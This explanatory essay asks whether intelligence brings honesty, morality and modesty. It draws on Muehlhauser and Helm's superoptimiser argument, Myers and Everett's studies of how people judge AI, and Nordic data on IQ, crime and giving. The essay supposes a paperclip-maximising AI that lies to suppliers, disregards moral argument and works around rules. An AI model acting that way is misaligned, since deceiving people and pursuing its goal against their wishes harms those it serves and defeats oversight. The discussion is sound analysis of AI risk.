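# Does intelligence bring morality, honesty and modesty, and why might an optimiser lack them?

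## What would it mean for intelligence to go with morality, honesty and modesty?

People tend to expect an intelligent agent to be good as well, meaning truthful, reasonable and aware of its own limits. Moral philosophers have long asked whether intelligence brings these traits, and psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on the question. It became a practical question when researchers began to think about machines far more capable than any human. If these traits improved with intelligence, such machines would need much less supervision.

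Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argued that intelligence in machines can't be expected to bring morality, honesty and modesty. They wrote the chapter for the Springer collection *Singularity Hypotheses* while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They objected to "superintelligence", the usual term for a machine much smarter than the smartest human, because scholars disagree about what intelligence is, the word "intelligence" has a history of bitter controversy, and laypeople associate it with pleasant traits such as honesty. AI researchers use it to mean only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. Muehlhauser and Helm call this ability "optimization power", and a machine with an enormous amount of it a "machine superoptimizer".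 More generally, an optimiser is any agent that chooses the actions it expects will best achieve its goal.

Their example is a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. From its optimisation power, we can infer that it will be very good at producing paperclips, but little else. We can't infer that it will always be honest, since it would judge a lie to a steel supplier, like any other action, by how many paperclips it yields. Nor can we infer that it will at some point decide it has made enough paperclips and turn to something else. Its power also gives us no reason to think it will be open to moral argument. It might follow every step of a proof that paperclips are not worth a forest, and still cut the forest down. A superoptimiser would not necessarily be a liar or a villain, but we can't infer from its power alone that it would be honest or moral.

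The rest of the chapter depends on the claim that optimisation power does not bring good character with it. Because it does not, somebody has to specify a powerful machine's goals, and Muehlhauser and Helm argue that this is extremely hard. They ask the reader to imagine a Golem Genie, an unstoppable being that will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. The genie has two troublesome properties, superpower and literalness. If it is told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each running the same blissful moment in a loop.

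Other moral theories do no better when they become a superoptimiser's goal. A machine that minimises human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. One that maximises the satisfaction of human desires might find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. Rules added from outside become obstacles for the machine to get round, and rules written into the goal need exact definitions of "harm" and "human", which nobody has.

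People cannot simply report what they value, either. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, men chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and those who missed the switch explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm end the chapter by recommending that machines aim at what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. They admit that nobody yet knows how to compute this, or whose wishes should count.

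The machine's literalness is the weakest part of the story, because a machine powerful enough to rebuild the universe could presumably work out what people meant by "pleasure". The argument still holds if the machine can understand what people meant but aims at the literal instruction anyway. This difference between understanding and caring recurs throughout the subject.

### Two meanings of intelligence

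People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, cite a re-analysis of more than 400 studies that found a general component in every one, accounting for around 40% of people's differences in performance. Psychologists call this component general intelligence, or *g*, and an IQ score is the familiar summary of it. The pattern is one of the best-established findings in psychology, but nobody knows what causes it.

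IQ is also a ranking. Legg and Hutter (2007) recount in *Universal Intelligence* that a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old originally had an IQ of 120. Today the score places a person relative to a comparison group whose average is set at 100. This suits people because they differ within a fairly narrow range, but it is a poor fit for machines, since one may outperform another by many orders of magnitude. Some classic test items, such as remembering digits or doing sums, are also trivial for a computer.

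Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' own definitions had in common and arrived at the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Muehlhauser and Helm adopt this idea in their chapter, citing a later version by Legg. The definition doesn't specify which goals an agent has or which mental faculties it uses to achieve them, so capacities no human has can also count as intelligence. To express the idea mathematically, Legg and Hutter give the agent a reward signal, a number that indicates how good its current situation is, and have it maximise the total. Muehlhauser and Helm want something broader than this formal definition, because an agent can have goals about the world itself. A paperclip maximiser in their sense aims for actual paperclips rather than a signal reporting them.

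The IQ measured in a study of cheating is different from a superoptimiser's ability to achieve its goals. The two overlap, since people with high IQs achieve many of their goals more easily. But applying a finding about IQ to machines requires an extra argument.

### Goals and character

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of tax returns in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but most people do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. In the same paper, Bostrom proposes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

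A person can value honesty as a means to something else or for its own sake. One shopkeeper might give correct change only because cheated customers do not come back, while another would give it even to a customer who could never find out. Their behaviour differs only when they could cheat without being caught.

"Morality" also covers two things, competence and motivation. Moral competence is knowing moral norms, foreseeing harm and being able to explain what is right or wrong. Moral motivation is caring about doing what is right, and acting on it. A successful fraudster may lack the motivation but have plenty of competence, because he has to know what his victims regard as fair dealing. Intelligence should help with competence, which is largely knowledge and reasoning, but its link to motivation is disputed. David Hume held that beliefs, even beliefs about what is good, cannot move anyone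 to act without some desire. Bostrom draws on this view but does not rest his thesis on it. Motivational internalists hold instead that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it.

Honesty means not trying to make others believe what one thinks is false. It differs from accuracy, which means being right. A forecaster who sincerely predicts sun is honest but inaccurate if it rains, and a liar who has bad information may say something true by accident.

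Modesty needs the most care, because the word covers three quite separate things:

- **Calibrated confidence** is being as sure of one's answers as one's record warrants. If someone is "90% sure" of a hundred answers, about ninety should be correct.
- **Modest self-presentation** is not boasting or claiming special treatment.
- **Restraint in aims** is being content with enough, and leaving room for the wishes of others. This is the modesty that the paperclip maximiser lacks.

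In humans, some of these traits seem to belong together. *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, a standard questionnaire, groups sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty under one heading, Honesty-Humility. We have no such reason to group them in an optimiser. Accuracy and calibrated confidence help with nearly any goal, since an agent that misjudges its chances makes worse plans, so we have good reason to expect a powerful optimiser to have both. This reasoning doesn't extend to honesty or restraint, because an agent can know precisely how likely its plan is to succeed while lying to everyone about it and never considering whether to stop.

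### Correlation, cause and guarantee

"Intelligence goes with honesty" can mean that the two are correlated among people, that intelligence makes people honest, or that any sufficiently intelligent agent must be honest. People easily confuse these claims, which need very different evidence.

A correlation describes how two traits vary together across a population. Its coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 0, a straight-line prediction of one trait from the other is no better than guessing the average, and at 1 the prediction is exact. In between, the larger *r* is, the further the best guess moves from the average. If intelligence and honesty correlated at .20, the best guess for someone one standard deviation (15 IQ points) above average in intelligence would be a fifth of a standard deviation above average in honesty.

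Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, suggest treating .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large. Familiar cases show why these thresholds are so low. Antihistamines relieve a runny nose with an effect equivalent to .11, and height and weight, which are visibly related, correlate at only .44 among American adults. The counts below use their rule of thumb for traits that vary by degree, 50 + 100*r*/3.

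| Correlation | For scale | Of 100 people in the upper half on one trait, number in the upper half on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no relation | 50 |
| .10 | small | about 53 |
| .20 | medium | about 57 |
| .30 | large | about 60 |
| .44 | height and weight, US adults | about 65 |

Even a large correlation, then, leaves about forty people in a hundred on the "wrong" side, so it is a poor basis for trusting any particular clever person. But a correlation can still matter a great deal across a population. Childhood test scores correlate with mortality at only about .15 to .2, yet Deary and colleagues report that a 15-point advantage in youth goes with a 20 to 25% lower risk of death and of several major illnesses up to several decades later.

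Squaring a correlation gives a misleading picture of its importance. Writers often do it when they want a correlation to look negligible, so that .30 "explains only 9% of the variance". Funder and Ozer illustrate the problem by tossing a nickel and a dime and paying out whichever coins land heads. The dime is worth twice the nickel, and its correlation with the payout is twice as large (.89 against .45), but squaring the two figures makes the dime appear to matter four times as much. Statistical significance can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a trivial correlation look important. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Meaningful Associations Redux* that almost any correlation is significant in a very large sample, including ones too small to be of any practical use.

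Causes are harder to establish than correlations. Intelligent people get more schooling, and Deary and colleagues think intelligence probably does lead to longer education, but they also think education has a small effect on intelligence. If schools taught children not to cheat, intelligent people would cheat less because they would stay longer and absorb more of the lesson. Intelligence would then be correlated with honesty, but not in a group that never went to school. This is why Muehlhauser and Helm are not persuaded when the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall cites the low crime rates of people with high IQs as a hopeful sign about machines. Whatever produces that pattern may lie in human brains and human societies.

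A correlation that holds in one population can fail outside it. Taller adults tend to be heavier because they share a body plan and are made of much the same materials. But a fan-blown nylon tube outside a car dealership can stand three times as tall as a man and weigh less than a toddler, and a knee-high anvil can weigh as much as the blacksmith who uses it. Neither object casts doubt on the .44 correlation between height and weight, because neither belongs to the population it describes.

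Bostrom pictures a space of possible minds in which human beings form one small, tight cluster, so that even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. A chapter by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox in the same Springer book takes a similar view. MIRI's notice *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013) summarises it as saying that humanity occupies "only a tiny portion of the design space of possible minds". Every correlation psychologists have measured between human intelligence and human character comes from inside this cluster. These correlations might also hold outside it if whatever produces them is present there, but we can't determine that from the coefficients alone.

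Muehlhauser and Helm most clearly deny that intelligence guarantees modesty or honesty. They write that a superoptimiser "will not necessarily be modest or honest", which is compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and these traits among people, and even with most actual machines turning out honest. They go further on moral argument, saying that optimisation power does not even "suggest" that the machine will listen. That is a claim about evidence, and it could be false even if there is no guarantee, for instance if the methods that make machines capable also tended to make them receptive to moral argument.

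One brilliant swindler is enough to refute the guarantee for human levels of intelligence. But a defender can reply that the guarantee holds only at much higher levels, where an agent would see moral truths that the swindler missed, and no survey of human beings can rule that out.

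## Why do people expect intelligent agents to be good?

Many people expect intelligent agents to have good character, though few would say that intelligence guarantees it. This may be partly because the word "intelligent", in ordinary use, covers more than reasoning well or achieving goals.

### What people mean by "intelligent"

For *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), the psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues at Yale asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or the lack of it. Other laypeople and a group of intelligence researchers then rated how characteristic each behaviour was of an ideally intelligent person.

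Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, reports that the laypeople's ratings fell into three clusters: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. The third cluster included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes, and being frank and honest with oneself and others. The researchers' ratings were much the same. Honesty was therefore part of what these Americans meant by intelligence, more than something they inferred from it. In this usage, "intelligent people are honest" is partly true by definition, as "good neighbours are considerate" is, so we can't infer anything from it about optimisation power.

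Sternberg's later experiments complicate the picture. Thirty adults in New Haven rated 156 behaviours for how typical they were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. Across the behaviours, ratings for intelligence correlated at .75 with those for wisdom but only .33 with those for creativity. That is, the raters usually thought that behaviour typical of an intelligent person was typical of a wise one too. When Yale students sorted the most typical behaviours into groups, fairness and concern for others appeared under wisdom. So Americans may assign much of morality to wisdom, a concept separate from intelligence but closely related to it.

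Fang and Keats (1987), in *A Cross-Cultural Study on the Conception of Intelligence*, asked schoolchildren, students, teachers and other adults in China and Australia to describe an intelligent child or adult. They sorted the answers into general ability, thinking ability and personality, then had people rate and rank the items within each category. People in the two countries differed a good deal over which thinking abilities mattered most, but largely agreed that personality is part of intelligence and strongly affects how it develops.

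Muehlhauser and Helm cite this work for the claim that Chinese people emphasise modesty in their concept of intelligence, along with analytical ability, memory, carefulness and perseverance. This presumably means modesty in how people present themselves rather than in what they aim for. But Yang and Sternberg surveyed Taiwanese Chinese people in 1997 and found both intellectual self-effacement and intellectual self-promotion among the components of their concept of intelligence. One trait on the list was knowing when to assert oneself and when to draw back.

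The Luo people of rural Kenya have four words for what English speakers call intelligence: *rieko*, *luoro*, *paro* and *winjo*. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) glosses them as intelligence based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative. *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence* (Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues, 2001) compared children's test scores and school marks with ratings of these qualities by other children, teachers and adults in one village. The four concepts appeared to form two groups, social-emotional competence and cognitive competence. Only the cognitive group, and only *rieko* among the four words, correlated with Western ability tests and with marks in English and mathematics.

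This shows that a community can use one word for two qualities even when one doesn't predict the other. When a Luo villager calls a respectful child intelligent, the villager isn't claiming that the child does well on tests, so an outsider who expects high marks might be wrong.

Curry argues that calling someone intelligent always means that they are comparatively good at solving problems the speaker thinks worth solving. Good behaviour will therefore count as intelligence where people put a high priority on getting on with their neighbours. The Chewa of Zambia, for example, treat obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. Curry also cites evidence that people in many cultures treat intelligence as a sign of virtue, and flouting social norms as a sign of low intelligence.

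### From one good trait to another

People also seem to infer one trait from another that they regard as distinct, so the meaning of the word can't be the whole explanation. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the "affect heuristic", the habit of answering a question by checking how one feels, is at least partly responsible. People feel good about intelligence, so when they wonder whether a clever stranger is also reliable, that feeling leads them to conclude that he probably is.

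The idea fits the way the traits laypeople associate with intelligence vary from place to place. Muehlhauser and Helm's general list includes self-confidence, while their list for Chinese people includes modesty. The two traits seem at odds, but people might associate either with intelligence if they admired it. However, Muehlhauser and Helm offer the heuristic only as a possible cause and do not test it.

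Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for when a good impression of one of a person's traits raises people's ratings of that person's other traits. The affect heuristic could be one cause of this effect.

Another explanation is that people's judgements of morality and competence affect each other. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), summarise decades of research in which people judge a stranger by whether he wishes them harm and whether he could carry it out. The first is a judgement of warmth or morality, and the second is a judgement of competence. Psychologists usually treat these as separate dimensions, since a capable person can be selfish. But in experiments by Stellar and Willer, which Myers and Everett cite, participants rated people who had behaved immorally as less competent, even while saying that moral character should have no bearing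 on job performance.

People may expect intelligent machines to be good because of anthropomorphism, the tendency to think of non-human things as if they were human. Someone who believes that clever people are usually decent may expect the same of a clever computer. Muehlhauser and Helm see this bias even in an expert, J. Storrs Hall, when he uses human crime rates as a reason for hope about machines.

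If the expectation comes only from a halo effect, people should infer morality from intelligence about as strongly as they infer intelligence from morality, and learning that an agent is intelligent should raise their estimates of all its other good traits equally. If people are only applying a belief about humans to machines, the inference should be no stronger for a machine than for a person.

### Tom and OmegaAI

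Myers and Everett ran nine studies to test whether people infer morality from intelligence, in machines and in people. They pre-registered the studies, meaning that they publicly recorded their plans before collecting the data. They report 3,895 participants in total, although the samples they list add up to 3,913.

Four of the nine were pilots about AI alone. In the first, people expected future AI to be more moral if they had read an optimistic expert account of how intelligent AI would become than if they had read a pessimistic one. The second described a particular AI that had done well or badly at vaccine research. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this test was flawed, because helping to make a vaccine sounds moral as well as intelligent. They described intelligence in general terms from then on.

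The first of the main studies, Study 1a, had 695 British participants. Each read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Participants were told that experts had run many tests and found the subject "extremely high" or "very low" in either intelligence or morality, and that they should accept this finding as correct. Intelligence meant the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. Participants then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be, answering one question per trait on a scale from 1 to 7.

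Those who read about a highly intelligent agent expected it to be more moral. The description accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings, equivalent to a correlation of about .33, which is large by Funder and Ozer's standards. That probably overstates how much intelligence matters to people's judgements in ordinary life. The study compared only extremes of intelligence. Participants were also asked what they expected "given" the agent's high intelligence, and even those who thought intelligence irrelevant had little else to base their ratings on.

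Participants also made the reverse inference, rating moral agents as more intelligent. This effect was slightly larger, accounting for 15% of the variation. They judged Tom especially unintelligent when he was immoral.

In Study 1b, 739 people rated the same agent twice, first after reading that it was low in one trait, and again after reading that a breakthrough had rapidly raised that trait. The breakthrough was an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI and a pill for Tom. This "augmentation" design, as Myers and Everett call it, lets participants see that only one thing about the agent has changed. When intelligence went up, morality ratings rose by about 0.2 of a point for Tom and 1.1 points for OmegaAI. When morality went up, intelligence ratings rose by about half a point for Tom and a full point for OmegaAI.

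Myers and Everett argue that a halo can't fully explain their results, partly because morality raised perceived intelligence more than intelligence raised perceived morality. In their data this was true of Tom, but the two effects were about equal for OmegaAI. People in the later studies distinguished sharply between different parts of morality, which is a better reason to doubt that a halo is the whole explanation.

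### When intelligence means only achieving goals

Study 1 left open what participants had in mind when they called a clever machine "moral". They might have meant only that it would know the rules. They might also have been using "intelligent" in the broad everyday sense that includes good character. Myers and Everett designed their remaining three studies to address both problems.

They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI had, which is very close to what Muehlhauser and Helm call optimisation power. They asked separately about moral competence and moral motivation. The three questions on motivation covered avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

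In Study 2a, with 353 people, a highly intelligent agent scored far higher on moral competence than an unintelligent one, an effect equivalent to a correlation of about .70. That difference is reasonable, but the intelligent agent also scored higher on moral motivation, with an effect equivalent to a correlation of about .40. Many participants inferred that OmegaAI wanted to help after learning that it was good at achieving its goals.

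Study 2b repeated this with the augmentation design and 362 people. In Study 3, another 365 people read about the breakthrough and then rated how much it would change each trait, on a slider from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". Participants in the earlier studies might have raised their ratings without noticing, or without believing that one trait affected the other. Those in Study 3 had to judge the connection explicitly, and on average they endorsed it.

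The table gives the size of the changes as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average change divided by how much the changes varied between participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Effect of raising intelligence on expected: | OmegaAI, Study 2b | Tom, Study 2b | OmegaAI, Study 3 | Tom, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
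| Dangerousness | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Expected moral competence rose even more than motivation (by 1.25 for both agents in Study 3). So people did distinguish knowing what is right from caring about it, but they expected intelligence to increase both.

Some participants may have ignored the special definition. In the story, experts still gave intelligence tests, and a sentence of instructions may not be enough to remove a familiar word's associations. The fairness question also included the phrase "unbiased and impartial", which someone could read as being about accuracy rather than caring about anyone. But the answers about wanting to help others are harder to explain this way, and the effects on motivation are large. These three studies are the best evidence that people draw the inference Muehlhauser and Helm warn against.

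It is less clear whether people draw this inference more readily about machines than about humans. Raising intelligence improved OmegaAI's perceived motivation more than Tom's in Study 2b, as it had perceived morality in Study 1b. Myers and Everett see this as a problem for the idea that people merely apply a belief about humans to machines. They suggest that people think decency comes naturally to humans, whereas a machine would have to work it out. But there was no such difference in Study 2a or Study 3. OmegaAI may have gained more in the before-and-after studies partly because its ratings started lower and had more room to rise. People may also distrust Tom's pill, since other researchers have found that people associate superhuman ability gained through brain enhancement with immorality. However, Tom took the same pill in Study 3, and participants there expected his motivation to improve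 as much as OmegaAI's. Anthropomorphism is therefore still a possible explanation for why people expect intelligent machines to be good.

### More trusted, but not reliably less feared

Greater intelligence did not consistently make AI seem less dangerous, though one might expect it to if people think a smarter machine will care more about avoiding harm. It made AI seem more dangerous in four of the nine studies, less dangerous in two, and neither in three. One of the two decreases was in the pilot about vaccines. The other was the −0.17 in Study 2b, which is so weak that the data would be about as likely if intelligence had made no difference.

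Trust changed much more clearly. In Study 2b, OmegaAI started almost two points below Tom on the seven-point trustworthiness scale but caught up after the breakthrough. In Study 3, participants expected the same breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

This isn't necessarily a contradiction. Myers and Everett propose that intelligence both raises and lowers people's sense of danger, because they expect a more capable agent to be able to do more harm but to be less inclined to. Study 3 gives this some support. Participants who expected a bigger improvement in moral motivation also expected more trustworthiness and less danger. Expected moral competence was not associated with less expected danger, and when motivation was held constant, it was associated with slightly less expected trustworthiness. People apparently aren't reassured when an agent understands right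 and wrong better but doesn't care more about doing right.

So it would be wrong to conclude that the public thinks smarter AI is safe. The greater worry is that people's fear seems to depend on what they think the machine wants. A paperclip maximiser has no ill will towards anyone, so people who look for malice would find none and might not fear it.

### Is the inference a mistake?

Myers and Everett describe a "moral illusion" of intelligence. Their experiments show that people infer goodness from intelligence, but not that this inference is wrong. They say that whether it is wrong depends on philosophical questions their data can't settle.

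The experiments also have several limitations. All the participants in the main studies were British and recruited online, and concepts of intelligence differ so much between Americans, Chinese and Luo that we can't assume the result would be the same everywhere. The participants judged imaginary agents from a paragraph of text. Someone who has used an AI system for a year knows much more about it than that experts rated it highly, and might give its intelligence more or less weight. Nobody in these studies had to hand over money or follow the machine's advice, so participants risked nothing by giving it a high trust rating. Most of the comparisons were also between a very unintelligent agent and an extremely intelligent one, and people might believe that an agent needs some intelligence to be moral without believing that more intelligence always makes it more moral. But in two of the pilots,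 which began with an AI comparable to current models, making it more intelligent still raised its expected morality.

The main defence of the participants is that they were making a sensible guess. If intelligence and decency go together in the agents people meet, then someone who knows only that an agent is intelligent should expect it to be more decent. Whether the two go together in humans is an empirical question. Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models tend to match human moral judgements more closely. Participants might also have assumed that whoever built OmegaAI would want it to behave well and would have made sure it did. Myers and Everett answer that the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence, but people routinely fill in what a story leaves out, and this is a natural assumption to make.

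The reply holds only as long as the cause of the pattern is present. Myers and Everett attribute the good behaviour of current models largely to deliberate safety training, and note that a capable model behaves differently if it never had that training or if its users have removed it. Somebody who reasons "it is very intelligent, so it will be good" will be right about the trained model but wrong about the other, and will be unable to tell which one they have. They may also see less need to pay for the training. Myers and Everett fear that the belief could undermine itself if people who expect smarter machines to be safer stop demanding the work that makes them safer.

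## Do more intelligent people behave more morally?

J. Storrs Hall cited the low crime rates of intelligent people as a hopeful sign about machines, and those low rates are real. Sweden and Finland tested nearly all their young men for military service and kept good records of crime, and in both countries the more intelligent men committed far fewer recorded crimes. In Sweden, they also gave to charity and voted more often. But the link largely disappears when researchers ask people for their moral opinions instead of looking up what they have done, and in two British samples it was reversed.

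### Crime

*Intelligence and Crime*, an encyclopedia article, reports that offenders score 8 to 10 IQ points lower than other people on average. It gives the correlation between IQ and crime as about −.20, which is a medium effect by Funder and Ozer's standards.

Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared the army test scores of Finnish men born in 1987 with nine official measures of offending. Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, quotes their main finding that, among the 21,513 men, those in the bottom three of nine score categories were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as those in the top three. The pattern was much the same for verbal, mathematical and spatial ability.

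Crime fell fairly steadily as scores rose, except at the two ends of the scale. The least able men offended slightly less than those just above them, and among the most able the decline levelled off or slightly reversed. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What is the effect of IQ on offending?*, found a clearer curve in American survey data, with less offending at both low and high IQs. These departures hardly change the overall pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that ever more intelligence would bring ever less wrongdoing. However, the ablest Finns committed so little recorded crime that their rate could hardly fall further.

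The largest study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by…* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), covers 700,514 Swedish men whose cognitive ability the army had tested at about 18. It uses court records up to 2009 to identify violent offences, including assault, robbery, threats and arson. Frisell's doctoral thesis, *Violent crime* (2012), reports that among the brothers in this group, 20% of those in the lowest of nine ability categories had at least one conviction for violence, compared with 1% in the highest.

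The twenty-fold gap is compatible with a medium correlation because it compares only the two ends of the intelligence scale, which together hold less than a tenth of all men. In Frisell's study, intelligence accounts for 7% of the variation across the whole range in men's underlying tendency to get a violent conviction, equivalent to a correlation of about −.26.

Many men who score well on intelligence tests are still violent. Of the 238,390 full brothers in the study, 6.6%, or about 15,700, had a conviction for violence. They averaged 3.9 on the nine-point intelligence scale, against 5.2 for the rest. If the convicted men's scores followed the usual bell curve, about one in six scored above the middle category, which means an IQ above about 104. That is about 2,600 violent men whom anyone judging by test scores would have expected to be safer than average. Four in five of the lowest-scoring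 men had no violent conviction.

#### Do clever offenders get away with it?

A conviction requires someone to report the crime, the police to find a suspect and a court to find him guilty. Frisell and colleagues cite Swedish surveys from 2006 and 2007 which suggested that victims reported only 34% of assaults, and prosecutors take a suspect to court in only about a fifth of the violent crimes known to the police. On those figures, more than nine in ten assaults never reach court. The researchers think part of the link they found probably arises because less able offenders are easier to identify, less deceptive, and worse at coping with interrogation and trial.

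Skill at avoiding conviction is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the most and least able men were equally violent, the most able would have to be roughly twenty times better at avoiding conviction, even for crimes like punching someone, where the victim may well know who did it. Frisell also points out that the link is about as strong in studies that ask people about their own antisocial behaviour. Those studies aren't decisive, since a man who would lie to the police might also lie to a researcher. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, accepts that cleverer offenders are somewhat better at evading arrest, but concludes that they appear less often in the records mainly because they commit fewer crimes. This seems right for violence, though evasion probably makes the difference look larger than it is.

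It is much less clear whether more intelligent people commit fewer crimes that take some skill. Frisell and colleagues counted only violent offences, and the Finnish records stop at 21, before most people have had the chance to embezzle from an employer or mislead an investor. So these studies can't rule out that more intelligent people do some wrong in ways the researchers didn't count.

#### Comparing brothers

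More intelligent men also tend to come from more fortunate homes, which might be what keeps them out of trouble. Frisell and colleagues first adjusted for family income, having a single mother and the size of the town. This made almost no difference, but these are crude measures of a childhood. The researchers therefore compared brothers, who share at least one parent and often grew up in the same house.

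They measured how ability relates to "liability", an underlying tendency to get a conviction. The model assumes that liability varies between men along a bell curve, and that only men above a certain threshold are convicted. Among men in general, liability was about 0.19 standard deviations lower for each step up the nine-point ability scale.

| Men compared | Change in liability per step of ability | Change to expect if shared background played no part |
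|---|---|---|
| Men in general | −0.19 | |
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.17 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.17 |

Between full brothers, the link is about half as strong as between men in general. At least part of the difference comes from error in the intelligence tests, not from family background. Brothers tend to be similar in ability, so when one outscores the other, a larger share of the gap is likely to be luck than when he outscores a stranger. This weakens the measured link between brothers even if their upbringing is irrelevant. The right-hand column shows how large this effect should be, assuming that the Swedish test was about as reliable as other good ones.

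Roughly 60 to 70% of the link between intelligence and violence remains when full brothers are compared, measured against that column. Frisell and colleagues conclude that family background explains some of the link but not most of it.

That still doesn't show that intelligence itself prevents violence. A man who does better on tests than his brother might also be less impulsive, and comparing brothers can't separate the two traits if they run in families to a similar degree.

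### Giving and voting

Staying out of court is a low standard of morality. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2025) looked for good deeds in the records of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men who had taken the army's tests. They checked whether each person had made a recorded gift to charity of at least 200 kronor (about $20) between 2012 and 2015, and whether they had voted in the 2009 European Parliament election. They also checked whether the person's household had owned a car that could run on a fuel such as ethanol or electricity.

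All three were more common among more intelligent men. Uppsala University's *Intelligence linked to behaviors that benefit society* (2025) gives the increases for each standard deviation of intelligence as 40% for giving, 31% for voting and 14% for owning such a car. These relative increases sound more impressive than they are because most men did none of these things. In a 2023 draft of the paper, with nearly identical results, Elinder and Erixson also give the changes in percentage points, which can be used to work out approximate numbers of men.

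| Of 100 men, number who: | Average ability | One standard deviation above average | The same, using the difference between twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 17 | 24 | 22 |
| Voted | 43 | 56 | 48 |
| Owned an eco-friendly car | 12 | 14 | 14 |

A man with an IQ of 115 was thus clearly more likely than average to give, but about three-quarters of such men had no recorded gift of $20 or more in four years.

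The last column comes from comparing twin brothers, who usually share parents, schools and neighbourhood. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that background explained about half of the original link across 5,786 pairs of twins. In the draft, the link with voting fell by more than 60% and the link with giving by less than 40%. Much of the voting habit seems to come from the home, while giving seems to depend more on something that differs between twins. The result for cars barely changed, but it was the weakest of the three to begin with, and Petrova reports that it was not statistically significant between twins in the published version.

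These tax records are better than most evidence about generosity because they don't rely on surveys, in which people misremember or exaggerate their good deeds. A tax reduction for larger gifts might have attracted men who were good at saving tax, but donors only had to give the charity their identity number, and the charity reported the gift. Elinder and Erixson also found no cluster of donations at the 2,000 kronor needed to qualify for the reduction.

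#### Whose good deeds count?

The registers leave out much of the good that people do. Someone who drives an elderly neighbour to hospital every week does more good than someone who gives 200 kronor once in four years, but only the donor appears in the data. The tax register also captured less than half of the money given to the approved charities. The rest included bequests, donations from organisations and small or anonymous gifts from individuals, such as coins in a collecting tin.

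One would expect educated people in particular to donate through official channels, vote in a European election and buy an unusual car. According to Uppsala University, education explains part of the link between intelligence and these deeds, but income does not. *Learning to give*, a study of siblings in Wisconsin, starts from the finding that educated people do more to help others, and traces this partly to genes and partly to shared upbringing. So intelligent people may do more of these particular deeds partly because they get more schooling.

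Elinder and Erixson accept that less intelligent people may be just as helpful in other ways, such as volunteering. They also say they don't regard voting or buying a green car as mainly unselfish. For example, someone might vote to lower their own taxes.

There is some evidence that the link extends beyond the deeds counted in the registers. A separate survey asked 581 men who had taken the army's tests to rate their altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the tests rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. That is a fairly small effect, and vanity can distort self-ratings, a problem the registers avoided. Some experiments that give people real money to share find that more intelligent people are more generous, while others find the opposite. Intelligence therefore seems to go with the kinds of public-spiritedness that Swedish registers record,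 and perhaps, more weakly, with generosity in general.

### Moral reasoning

If intelligence makes people more moral by helping them see what is right, it should have its clearest effect on moral judgement. Psychologists have measured this effect in several ways, with disappointing results.

The best-known approach comes from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife if he can't afford it. Kohlberg was interested in their reasons rather than whether they said yes or no. He placed fear of punishment at a low stage of moral development, respect for law and other people's expectations higher, and general principles of justice at the top.

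We would expect intelligent people to do well in the interview, because it rewards understanding a complicated situation and explaining a view of it, much as a verbal test would. So even a strong link between intelligence and interview scores would mainly be evidence about moral competence. A fluent speaker could give a principled answer about the drug and still walk past someone in need.

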